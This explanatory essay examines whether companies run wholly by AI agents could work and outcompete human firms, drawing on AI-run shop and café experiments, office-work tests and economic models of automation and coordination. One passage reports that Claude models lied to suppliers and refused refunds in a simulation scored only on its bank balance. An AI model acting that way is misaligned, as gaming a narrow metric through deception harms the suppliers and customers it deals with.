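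In August 2026, Andon Labs reported that the shop had dismissed a worker for the first time. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had only given the worker warnings and arranged extra training. Eventually people at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

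So a person started the process, and people made the final decision. The lab's co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. Forgetting a policy for months is a more serious weakness in a manager than being slow to fire someone, because the manager could also forget a tax deadline or a safety inspection.

Andon Labs, rather than the shop, employs the workers and guarantees their pay. This protects them from Luna's mistakes, but it also leaves part of an employer's job out of the experiment.

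By August, the shop had made sales but no profit. A reporter from the news site SFGate visited in September. The headline, which Slashdot reposted, was "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

In Stockholm, an AI agent called Mona has run a café since mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) relays an Associated Press report on the café's first weeks. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, got permits for outdoor tables and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas made the food and drinks and received instructions on Slack.

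Mona was worse at everyday ordering. Some days it bought too much bread, and other days it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona no longer has access to it. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent over $16,000, some of it on one-time setup costs.

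Six months later the café was still losing money. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running Mona equalled or exceeded the day's revenue.

The café's main problem is that it has hardly any customers, so this is weak evidence that AI managers are too expensive. If ten people spend $8 each, the café takes in $80, which wouldn't pay a human manager for the day either. The same fees would be a small expense in a busy café, as long as Mona didn't need to process much more text to serve more people.

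It's unclear how much of this is the AI's fault, since many new shops and cafés with human managers also lose money in their first months, and some never make a profit. Andon Labs didn't open a second café nearby with the same budget and a human manager, so we can't tell whether a person would have attracted more customers. The two businesses do show that an AI agent can open a shop and keep it going for months, though it makes some odd mistakes.

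They also had closer supervision than an ordinary company could afford. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers the lab's earlier vending machines, explains that staff could check almost every customer conversation because there were few machines. But staff couldn't read everything the agents wrote, so the lab had other AI agents monitor those running the machines.

### Businesses that exist only online

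Shops need people to carry boxes and make coffee, so AI can't run them entirely until robots can do this work. An online business is a fairer test of premise 1, because in principle AI could do all of its work.

In practice, people have stayed involved in these businesses too. Listen's "zero-person company" relied on people to open its accounts and approve its spending, and Polsia's founder still makes its decisions. People may put in few hours, but these powers are important because someone who can refuse to pay for something can stop almost any plan.

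Skyfall AI wants to buy an existing business for its AI to run, which could be more informative than opening a new shop. The business would already have customers, so a lack of demand wouldn't hide how well the AI manages it. It would also have accounts from when people ran it. If Skyfall published the profits from before and after the change, and made few other changes at the same time, readers could see whether the AI had helped. One business would still be a small sample, and Skyfall would have a strong incentive to give it extra support.

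Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter called Prebid Brief, which would tell people who sell equipment to cities which park and water projects were getting money, before the cities asked for bids. To write the first issues, Fable 5.2 read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. It also drew up prices and a marketing plan, and recorded what equipment cities already owned and how old it was.

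Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced this by the end of a semester. Fable 5.2 estimated a 20–40% chance of success. It began scheduling the work of running the business and asked to send public records requests. Mollick then told it to make only a demonstration, because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a business run by one of the newest models, but it ended before the first sale. The plan relied on some infrastructure that didn't exist yet, and Mollick didn't know how well Fable 5.2 would handle sales and marketing. He guessed that he could make a serious attempt at the business by adding a few hours of human work a week. That would make it a mixed company with very little human labour.

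### Older failures and newer models

All four entries in the table of real businesses began with models older than Fable 5.2. Whether their failures still matter depends on what caused them.

Of these failures, newer models seem most likely to overcome forgetfulness. Claudius went back to giving discounts, Luna lost track of its attendance policy and Mona forgot its orders. But in Vending-Bench 2, the top models work as steadily at the end of the simulated year as at the beginning. Better tools also help. For example, Mona doesn't have to remember outstanding orders if the software lists them before it places a new one. Still, a real company has much more to keep track of than one vending machine, and nobody has published a year-long test of the newest models on a real business.

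Early AI models that ran businesses were too generous, and some later ones have been too ruthless. Anthropic thought that Claudius gave too much away because it had been trained to be helpful. Later Claude models lied to suppliers and refused refunds in a simulation that judged them only on their bank balance. An owner therefore can't necessarily trust an AI-run business just because it no longer gives away its stock. The example of GPT-6 Astra suggests that developers may be able to avoid both extremes.

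The lack of customers may have little to do with the model's age. A newer agent running Andon Market would have the same location and lease. It might choose better products or advertise more cleverly, which is what people hire good managers to do, but none of the tests so far measures that ability well. Vending-Bench simulates customers with a formula, whereas the café had to attract real people.

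The best evidence on current models comes from ordinary office work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

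Epoch's staff do research, which is harder to automate than answering customers' emails, and a research group may set a higher standard than many employers. An average of 82% could be good enough for work that someone checks afterwards, especially if the AI costs far less than an employee. It is less reassuring in a company with no people, where nobody catches the remaining mistakes before they reach a customer or affect the next decision.

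The models' weaknesses in research also differed from Claudius's. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These are failures of judgement, which a manager needs more than most employees do. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. An AI manager with that habit might replace an employee with an AI that did the job worse.

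## The advantages an AI workforce could give a company, and what limits them

According to premise 2, if AI systems become as good as people at every job in a company, a company run by AI would be cheaper, faster or better than one with people in it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a case for this in *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He thinks the fact that AI workers are software matters more than how clever a single AI might be, which most people focus on too much. A company can copy AI workers, merge what they learn, give them more time to think and turn them into cheap specialists. He adds that a successful AI-run company could copy itself whole, so such companies would evolve much faster than human ones.

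Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such companies would work. The essay assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can, which no developer had built by late 2026.

### What a company can do with workers that are software

A company could copy an exceptional AI engineer, skills and judgement included, which it can't do with a human one. Patel imagines Google running a million AI engineers, each as good as its best people. The company could spread the cost of training over all the copies, so it could afford to give them far more expertise than any person has time to acquire. It could also copy a whole team that works well together.

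He expects copying to change management even more. No chief executive can personally supervise 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's code and answer every customer, all following the same plan.

Copying an AI model was already easy in late 2026, but even the best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, which limited the value of the copies. Each running copy also needs computing power, which was scarce. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting about a third of the new supply. Most other companies rent their models from developers like these, and their competitors can rent the same ones. A company therefore gains an edge from copying only if it has added something of its own, such as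 better instructions or years of records.

Merging would let a company combine what all its copies learn. A human chief executive sees filtered reports and a few dashboards, but the central AI Patel describes would absorb every customer conversation and engineering decision. It could do this through summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal states, or changes to its weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Patel thinks miscommunication would almost disappear. In a footnote, though, he suggests that the copies might do better to keep using something like words, because having to be brief forces the sender to work out what matters.

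In late 2026, AI systems could do only a small part of this. Developers freeze a model's weights when they release it, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that what looks like memory is a separate database the model can consult. If researchers try to update the weights while the model is in use, it usually loses some of its earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The forum essay *When Memories Get Good* proposes that models instead rely on good summaries, detailed documentation and the ability to read a great deal of text at once. Copies of a model can already share such notes, as office workers do. But notes help only if the AI looks at them, and Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, lost track of an attendance policy it had written.

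Patel still regarded this as a serious weakness in November 2026. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. But he didn't expect the weakness to last. Eleven days earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he had predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

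A company can also buy more thinking for its most important decisions. With enough computing power, an AI could do the equivalent of a million hours of human thinking on a decision due on Monday. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive. If Google were considering buying eBay, for example, the AI could simulate how regulators would respond and compare a thousand alternatives.

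Current models can use more computing on a hard problem, which helps most when they can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. There is less evidence that it helps in business. In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, GPT-6 Astra cost about $700 more to run for a year than GPT-6 Sol and earned about $1,100 more, a difference small enough to be chance. A company could use AI to simulate a regulator, but the quality of the simulation would depend on the company's information about that regulator. A human chief executive could order the same simulation, so a company wouldn't need to be run entirely by AI to have this advantage.

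Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one, usually on a narrower range of tasks. The small model costs less to run, whereas human specialists take years to train and usually charge more than generalists. Patel expects AI specialists to differ more in their skills than in their general knowledge, because facts take up little space in a model. He notes that a fairly small model already contains more information about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has. In late 2026, developers could already distil models, but nobody had shown that a company could run on such specialists without people to handle the cases they weren't trained for.

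### Speed and working hours

An AI agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a full-time employee, and it can do many tasks faster than a person. A human company can hire night shifts, but each shift has to explain its work to the next.

How much AI's speed helps a company depends on how long the company spends waiting for others. Suppose a project takes ten days of work and ten days of waiting for a customer's answers and a permit. If AI did the work instantly, the project would still take ten days. Speed helps most when both sides of a deal are automated, as in the story of the steelmaker whose software buys only from suppliers that answer in seconds.

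### What one task might cost

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) argue in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* that a company comparing a salary with the price of an AI service should also count the cost of developing the system, divided by the expected number of uses, and the risk of errors, broken rules and a damaged reputation. People make mistakes too, so the cost of employing them should also include an allowance for risk.

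In this example with invented figures, an insurer settles 100,000 small claims a year. An employee costs $80,000 a year and handles 4,000 claims, or $20 per claim. The AI uses $1 of computing per claim, and the insurer spreads the $200,000 setup cost over one year's claims. A person checks one AI decision in ten, at $10 per check. Each mistake that reaches a customer costs $200 to fix, and employees make one such mistake per 100 claims.

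| Cost per claim | Employee | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay or computing | $20 | $1 |
| Setting up the system | – | $2 |
| Checks by a person | – | $1 |
| Total before mistakes | $20 | $4 |
| Mistakes | $2 (error rate 1%) | $18 (error rate 9%) |
| Total | $22 | $22 |

The AI saves money until its error rate reaches 9%, nine times the employee's. In general, the break-even error rate is the employee's error rate plus the ratio of the saving before mistakes to the cost of one mistake, which here is 1% + $16/$200 = 9%.

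If a mistake costs $2,000, perhaps because customers sue, the break-even error rate falls to 1.8%. Company size also matters. For an insurer with only 10,000 claims a year, the set-up cost is $20 per claim, and the AI breaks even only if it never makes a mistake.

A fully AI-run insurer would also have to beat a rival that uses the same AI but keeps the human checker. Removing the checker saves at most $1 per claim, and a rise of half a percentage point in the error rate would wipe that out, because 0.5% of $200 is $1. So even if the AI were far cheaper than an all-human claims department, the company could gain almost nothing by removing its last people.

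### The slowest necessary step

An AI that seems nearly as good as a person at each step of a job can be much worse at the whole job. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production, named after the faulty rubber seal that led to the destruction of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, helps explain why. In his model, a product needs many steps, and the quality of each one multiplies the quality of the rest. If a worker does each of ten steps correctly 99% of the time, about 90% of the products have no faults. At 95% per step, only about 60% do.

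Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this in *O-Ring Automation* to workers who divide a fixed amount of time among their tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, an article Alex Imas co-wrote, lays out the algebra. In a small example, a worker has eight hours for four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the four qualities multiplied together, so two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If software takes over two of the tasks at the same quality of 2, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64.

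If the company then gives all four tasks to the software, output falls back to 16. Replacing the worker would be justified on quality alone only if the software reached 4 on the last two tasks, twice what the worker managed without help. However, the company would save a salary and could run many copies of the software, so it might still win customers who prefer a low price to high quality. The example also assumes that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality, but the gain is often smaller.

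The same logic applies to whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors per user than a computer in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Jones calls tasks like this weak links, because output can't rise much until they improve too.

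Some of the best evidence on how this works in practice comes from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They covered three generations of AI tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work on their own. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread.

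| What they measured | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 30% |

Lines of code rose even more, to about 17 times the earlier level. Most of this gain never reached users, because people still had to review the changes, combine them and decide what to release.

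The researchers estimate how easily a large amount of AI output can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage, a measure economists call the elasticity of substitution. Any value below 1 means that the stage needs both inputs. Their estimate is 0.25, which strictly limits the gains. If 1% more incoming code raises a stage's output by 0.5%, their formula implies that even an infinite amount of incoming code would raise that output by only about 26% with human effort unchanged.

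Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised experiment, although Demirer and colleagues ran the same test on tools without AI as a check. They couldn't measure software quality directly, and their data leave out programs that companies write for their own use. Results may differ in other industries, because AI is further along in software than almost anywhere else.

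The study measured people working with AI, so its evidence is about mixed companies, where it shows that people are a bottleneck. A company without people would avoid this bottleneck if its AI could review and publish software well enough. In the researchers' model, the possible gain has no upper limit once AI needs no human help at any stage. Weak links therefore make premise 1 harder to satisfy but make premise 2 more plausible if premise 1 holds. A company that is 95% automated may be only a little ahead of its rivals, and the large gain may come with the last 5%.

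Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find a similar pattern when they simulate the American economy. If AI continues past trends, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive around 2060, and only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

Some bottlenecks lie outside the company. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. More new apps were being released, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. The extra apps may have been poor, or customers may have needed longer to find them. A software company with no employees would have the same difficulty getting people to use its products.

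### Copies make the same mistakes

Copies of the same AI understand one another easily, which Patel considers a strength, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss a tenth of all errors, independently of each other, together they miss only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses exactly the same errors, together they still miss one in ten. Real copies would probably fall somewhere in between, because a company can give them different instructions and information. In Anthropic's shop, for example, the AI chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots.

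Copies of the same AI can also all make the same mistake. If one of an insurer's 25 claims handlers misunderstands the rule on flood damage, a colleague may notice, but if the insurer's AI misunderstands it, every copy may reject every valid flood claim. Thousands of customers can then sue together over the same complaint. A fraudster who discovers a trick that works on one copy can use it on all of them.

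This is a reason to keep the human checker in the insurance example. Someone who checks one claim in ten catches at most a tenth of scattered mistakes, but would soon notice that the company was rejecting every flood claim. A fully AI-run company could get some of the same protection by having another developer's model check the work, though the two models might share some errors if they learned from similar data. But a company that finds a shared error can correct it everywhere in an afternoon, much faster than it could retrain 25 people.

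### Physical work, local knowledge and trust

Robots are improving faster at some jobs than at others. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil, who helped develop the essay, still has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

Some physical work will be automated as soon as office work, or sooner. In the article he co-wrote, Imas argues that lorry drivers may be at more risk than management consultants, because driving makes up most of a long-haul driver's job. Consultants do research, analyse data, prepare presentations and deal with clients, so automating one of these tasks leaves the others. Companies are already testing driverless lorries on some routes, and some warehouses abroad run around the clock with very few people.

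Local knowledge is harder to copy because much of it isn't written down. An experienced buyer may know that one supplier promises delivery tomorrow but delivers next week, or that another will make an emergency delivery for a longtime customer. Patel assumes that AI workers would have this kind of knowledge and pass it on intact. A newly installed model would have to learn it, and models that can't update their weights must keep it in notes. Every branch of the company can then use those notes, although what they record about suppliers in Stockholm may not help a branch in San Francisco.

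Trust is a limit that better AI may not remove. Some clients want to discuss a lawsuit or a redundancy plan with a person, even if an AI would give the same advice. A company can keep a few people for those clients and automate the rest of its work. Customers who buy batteries or cheap insurance may not care who runs the company, so the advantage of keeping people will vary widely between industries.

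### Automating the bottlenecks

Every bottleneck gives companies a reason to remove it, as Dominic Coey argues against Jones and Tonetti in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In their model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks, but Coey argues that companies would put their research money into the tasks that hold everything else back. He also suggests treating AI as a growing population of digital workers, which could relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. But he admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

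The incentive to automate is strongest for the last human task in a job. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. The company has to keep employing the workers if they still have nineteen other tasks, but it can save all of their salaries if that task is the only one left. A reader of the article that Imas co-wrote concluded that workers may become more valuable with each task that AI takes over, until the company suddenly doesn't need them.

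Companies may even give AI some tasks that people do better. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps. When AI does the steps before and after another step, it can be cheaper to have AI do that one too. For example, an insurer might use AI to read claims and write replies, but employ a person who is slightly better at judging photographs of the damage. If passing each claim to that person and back costs more than the extra accuracy is worth, the AI will judge the photographs too. The researchers find that companies tend to use AI for a step when it already does the neighbouring ones.

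This reply works best for steps inside the company, such as reviewing code or checking claims, where engineers can measure errors and try to reduce them. It works less well when the company is waiting for someone else. An insurer can't automate a customer's decision to trust it, or make a court hear a case sooner by buying more computing power.

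## Coordination costs: how large AI-run companies could grow and when they displace human ones

Some bottlenecks come from a company's size. Five people in a bakery can easily agree on the day's plan, but a company of five thousand needs managers, meetings and reports, and still loses track of things. If AI systems could avoid these problems, an AI-run company might grow much larger than any human-led one and therefore produce more cheaply. AI could also make it easier for small companies to trade with one another, which would reduce the advantage of being large.

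### Why companies exist

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist. A bakery could in principle buy every hour of work on the open market, but each morning the owner would have to find someone to knead the dough, agree on a price and check the result. The costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them are called transaction costs. Hiring a baker replaces hundreds of small deals with one contract. Coase's answer, as *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) summarises it, is that companies expand when directing work internally costs less than buying it, and shrink when it costs more.

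Imas and colleagues give three reasons why companies don't keep growing until one employs everyone, which by that logic might eliminate transaction costs. People have limited attention, details get lost each time one person hands work to another, and employees in a large organisation start to pursue their own goals. Beyond some size, these problems cost more than the company saves by avoiding the market.

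Companies also use hierarchy to protect their experts' time. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, describe management by exception, in which junior staff solve the ordinary problems and pass only the hard ones up. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924 that routine details never reached him: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." A company that can copy its best expert has much less need for this kind of hierarchy.

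AI could therefore lower both the cost of managing work inside a company and the cost of buying it from others. Whether companies grow or shrink depends on which cost falls further.

### An economy of fourteen workers

*Organizing Intelligence*, the Google DeepMind paper by Imas and colleagues, focuses on costs inside the company. It distinguishes competence (how well workers do their tasks) from coordination (how well they combine their efforts). The paper introduces its model with an imaginary economy of fourteen people.

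| Role | Number of people | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

Every company needs both coding and writing. Its competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills, which is 2 divided by (1/coding + 1/writing). As with the weak links in the previous section, a low score in one skill greatly reduces the result. A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has an ordinary average of 5 but a harmonic mean of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5. That is almost three times the competence of any member working alone, even though no one's skills have improved. The paper calls this "mosaic intelligence".

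Output per worker also depends on the number of workers, *m*:

output per worker = competence × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(coordination − 1)

The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work. It rises quickly in a small team and then levels off, and φ, which the paper sets at 7/4, determines how large it is. The last term is the cost of working with more colleagues. As long as coordination is below 1, this term keeps shrinking as the company grows. The best size is the point at which the two effects balance:

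m* = φ/(1 − coordination) − 1

For coders and writers, this is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or six workers. More skilled workers make a company more productive at every size, but they don't make it worth growing, because the formula doesn't include competence.

The twelve specialists produce the most when split into two companies of six, which together make 165.3 units. One company of twelve would make 158.9. The coordinators are the worst in the economy at both tasks, and each would produce little more than 2 units alone. But adding one to each company raises the best company size to seven and total output to 182.0, so each coordinator adds about 8 units.

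These numbers determine pay. The paper measures money in units of the cost of running one copy of an AI, and each unit of output sells for 0.3. Coders earn 1.49 when they work only with other coders and 4.13 when they also work with writers, although their skills are the same. Coordinators earn 2.41, compared with 0.70 if they worked alone. Anyone who stays out of these companies gets 0.25 elsewhere.

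### Why a human team can beat a better AI

Suppose a company can rent an AI that scores 4 in both coding and writing. The average person in this economy has a competence of 1.69 when working alone, and the best has 1.8, so the AI easily outperforms any individual. But a team of six human specialists produces 13.8 units per person, while six copies of the AI that coordinate equally well produce about 11 each. If a person and a copy cost the same, the human team is cheaper per unit.

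Copies of an AI all have the same strengths and weaknesses, so adding more of them doesn't fill any gaps. A benchmark that compares one AI with one person would miss this. The paper's model allows only one type of AI, but a real company could combine an AI that is excellent at coding with another that is excellent at writing, and the AI team would have mosaic intelligence too. The human advantage would last only as long as people differ from one another in useful ways that AIs don't.

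Better coordination, unlike better competence, makes larger companies worthwhile.

| Average coordination | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

At 1, extra workers no longer get in the way of the others. Above 1, which Imas and colleagues call "supercooperative", every extra worker makes the rest more productive, however many there are. They think AI might reach this level because copies of a model can pass on everything they are working on without summarising it, and can pursue the same objective. They leave open whether and when it will.

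Just above the threshold, the advantage of size grows slowly. With a coordination of 1.05, a company of a million copies would produce about 60% more per copy than a company of a hundred. That is still enough to win a price war if every company pays the same for its AI, and a smaller rival can't catch up without growing as large.

Demand then limits how large a company can grow. The model has a "deep" market, where buyers take any amount at the going price, and a "niche" market, where buyers want no more than 200 units. A giant company can take over the deep market but has no room to grow in the niche one. Even in a large market, the number of workers may eventually fall again if coordination keeps improving, because each copy would produce so much that a company could supply all its customers with fewer copies. The company could then dominate its industry with a smaller workforce, human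 and AI, than before.

### Four kinds of AI

The paper compares four kinds of AI. "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is at least as good as the average person working alone. Supercompetent AI is better than everyone at both tasks but coordinates no better than people do. Supercooperative AI crosses the coordination threshold but does not beat the best people at their tasks. Superintelligent AI crosses the threshold and also beats the best people at their tasks.

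| Kind of AI | Competence | Coordination | Best size of an AI-only company | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 copies | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 7 copies | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | No limit | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

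With minimal AGI, everyone keeps their job, but specialists take a 30% pay cut. The price of the product falls from 0.30 to about 0.20 because any company can add copies of the AI at a constant cost, so customers no longer pay extra for the scarcity of good workers.

Supercompetent AI is seven times as competent, yet its companies still have only about seven copies each. Specialists earn a small fraction of what they used to. Coordinators used to earn less than specialists but now earn more, because helping seven highly competent copies work together is worth more than decent coding.

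Supercooperative AI reverses this. It doesn't need human coordinators, and about one of the two loses their job. A single giant AI company takes over the deep market, although its AI is no more competent than the average person. In the niche market, human-only companies survive alongside mixed ones.

Twelve people still have jobs once AI is better than them at everything, because they cost less than AI. A specialist who accepts a wage of 0.27 costs about a quarter as much as a copy of the AI. If the same people could earn 1 elsewhere, the cost of a copy, no company would hire them. The paper proves that when AI beats every possible combination of people in every skill and costs no more, all companies are AI-only. It also warns that the superintelligent case describes AI that has only just crossed the threshold, and doesn't cover employment if AI keeps improving.

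Specialists' pay falls, but they can still buy about as much of the product. A specialist who earned 4.15 when a unit cost 0.30 could buy about 14 units. With supercompetent AI, the specialist earns 0.39 and can still buy about 14, because the price has fallen below 0.03. But the specialist can afford less of everything that hasn't become cheaper, which might include housing.

### How people lose their jobs gradually or suddenly

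To study the transition, Imas and colleagues raise the pay people can get elsewhere from 0.25 to 1, so the cheapest person costs as much as an AI copy. They then improve the AI in two ways.

In the first case, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI competence rises from 3 to 3.4. One mixed company supplies the niche market. It employs the equivalent of 4.58 specialists at the start and 2.39 when competence reaches 3.15. When competence reaches about 3.30, the last specialist leaves and the company becomes AI-only, which is within-firm displacement.

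The AI displaces the specialists once its competence reaches 3.3, well below the 5 of a balanced human team. Specialists make this company more competent but less coordinated, because their coordination of 0.75 lowers the average. When the AI's competence is 3.3, the gain in skill from using specialists is (5 − 3.3)/3.3, or about 0.52. The loss is the coordination gap of 0.21 multiplied by the natural logarithm of one plus the number of workers. With about eleven workers, the loss is also about 0.52, so any further improvement in the AI leaves the company better off without the specialists. In a larger company, this would happen at a lower level of AI competence.

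In the second case, AI competence stays at 4 and coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. People and AI now end up in separate companies. The figures below come from the paper's formula, applied on either side of the tipping point at about 0.852.

| AI coordination | Output per AI copy | Output per person in the best human team | Specialists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 0.86 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 0 |

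If each copy produces 5% more, specialist employment falls from twelve to zero. This is between-firm displacement. The jobs disappear because an AI-run rival has become slightly cheaper, without any manager at a human company deciding to automate.

Job losses are gradual when a mix of people and AI works better than either alone, because the best mix shifts a little with each improvement in AI. They are sudden when mixing works badly, for example because the better workers are also the better coordinators and do best among themselves. An industry can move from gradual to sudden losses, even after several years of slow decline.

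In the second case, specialists' pay falls before their employment does. They earn 1.14 at a coordination of 0.80, and their pay drops towards 1 as the tipping point approaches. Falling pay at companies that still have all their staff could therefore be an early sign of trouble, though pay can fall for many other reasons.

The gradual case is harsher than it sounds, because by the time it begins, AI has already replaced the human-only companies in the niche market and more than half of the specialists are out of work. Both coordinators are unemployed throughout both cases. The sudden case is probably too abrupt. All twelve specialists are equally productive in a balanced team, so the same small improvement in AI makes all of them uncompetitive. Real companies differ in their costs, customers and debts, and would fail at different times, though each failure could still be sudden for that company's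 staff.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes perfect competition. Companies can't influence prices, they earn just enough to cover their costs, and a newcomer can enter whenever there is money to be made. A newcomer can even propose to reorganise a whole industry, and it succeeds if nobody ends up worse off. The most efficient arrangement therefore always wins immediately. We can use the model to work out which kind of company would be more efficient, but not whether real customers and investors would move to that company, because the model assumes they would (premise 3 of the argument).

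In the model, companies can also rent as many AI copies as they like at a fixed price, whereas computing power was scarce in late 2026. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, limited capacity, rigid supply contracts and competition among AI providers to keep any single company from growing indefinitely. They offer no forecast and describe their formula for output as a little "ad hoc", so the exact thresholds, such as 0.852, can't be used to predict when a real industry might reach a tipping point. The more general parts of the paper support the broader claims about what changes a company's size and when job losses are sudden.

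### How well AI agents work together

Coordination is the key variable in the model, and AI was still weak at it in 2026. According to Imas and colleagues, Toby Ord's *Swarm scaling* (2026) found that a team's output grows much more slowly than the number of agents. In the model's terms, coordination was between 0.48 and 0.68, below the 0.75 of the imaginary coders, so doubling the number of agents would raise output by only about 40–60%. Adding agents also brought roughly half the gain of letting a single agent think for longer.

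With Ord's figures, the formula for the best size gives a company of between two and five copies. This range depends on the paper's choice of φ, so it is only a rough illustration. The estimates also leave out speed. A hundred agents that finish in a day what one agent would finish in two months may be worth the extra cost, even if much of their work is wasted.

Earlier studies found worse failures. The paper cites a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues in which teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, often because they worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work or didn't check results properly. Another 2025 study, by Kim and colleagues, found that adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on plans where each step depended on the one before, and that agents working without coordination amplified errors up to 17 times. Both studies used models more than a year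 old, so the exact failure rates are probably out of date. Similar types of failure still occur in real businesses, such as Anthropic's shop, where two agents spent nights exchanging messages about eternity.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, looks like strong evidence on the other side. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 of its agents had solved the problem in 88 hours, which would be about a century of work for a single agent. No human organisation could assemble 10,000 mathematicians and get a proof from them in four days.

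But a large number of agents isn't evidence that they coordinated well. If 10,000 agents each try a different approach and one succeeds, the project succeeds, even if the agents hardly communicate. In an interview on September 17, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time. According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers also find that agents they train as a team tend to give up on dividing the work and work separately.

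Mathematics suits this way of working because software can check a proof, so thousands of failed attempts do no harm. Most companies can't work like that. If the sales department promises delivery in March and the factory plans for May, more attempts won't fix the conflict. The Navier–Stokes result shows that a company could put an enormous AI workforce on a research problem with a checkable answer, but it is much weaker evidence that 10,000 agents could run an airline.

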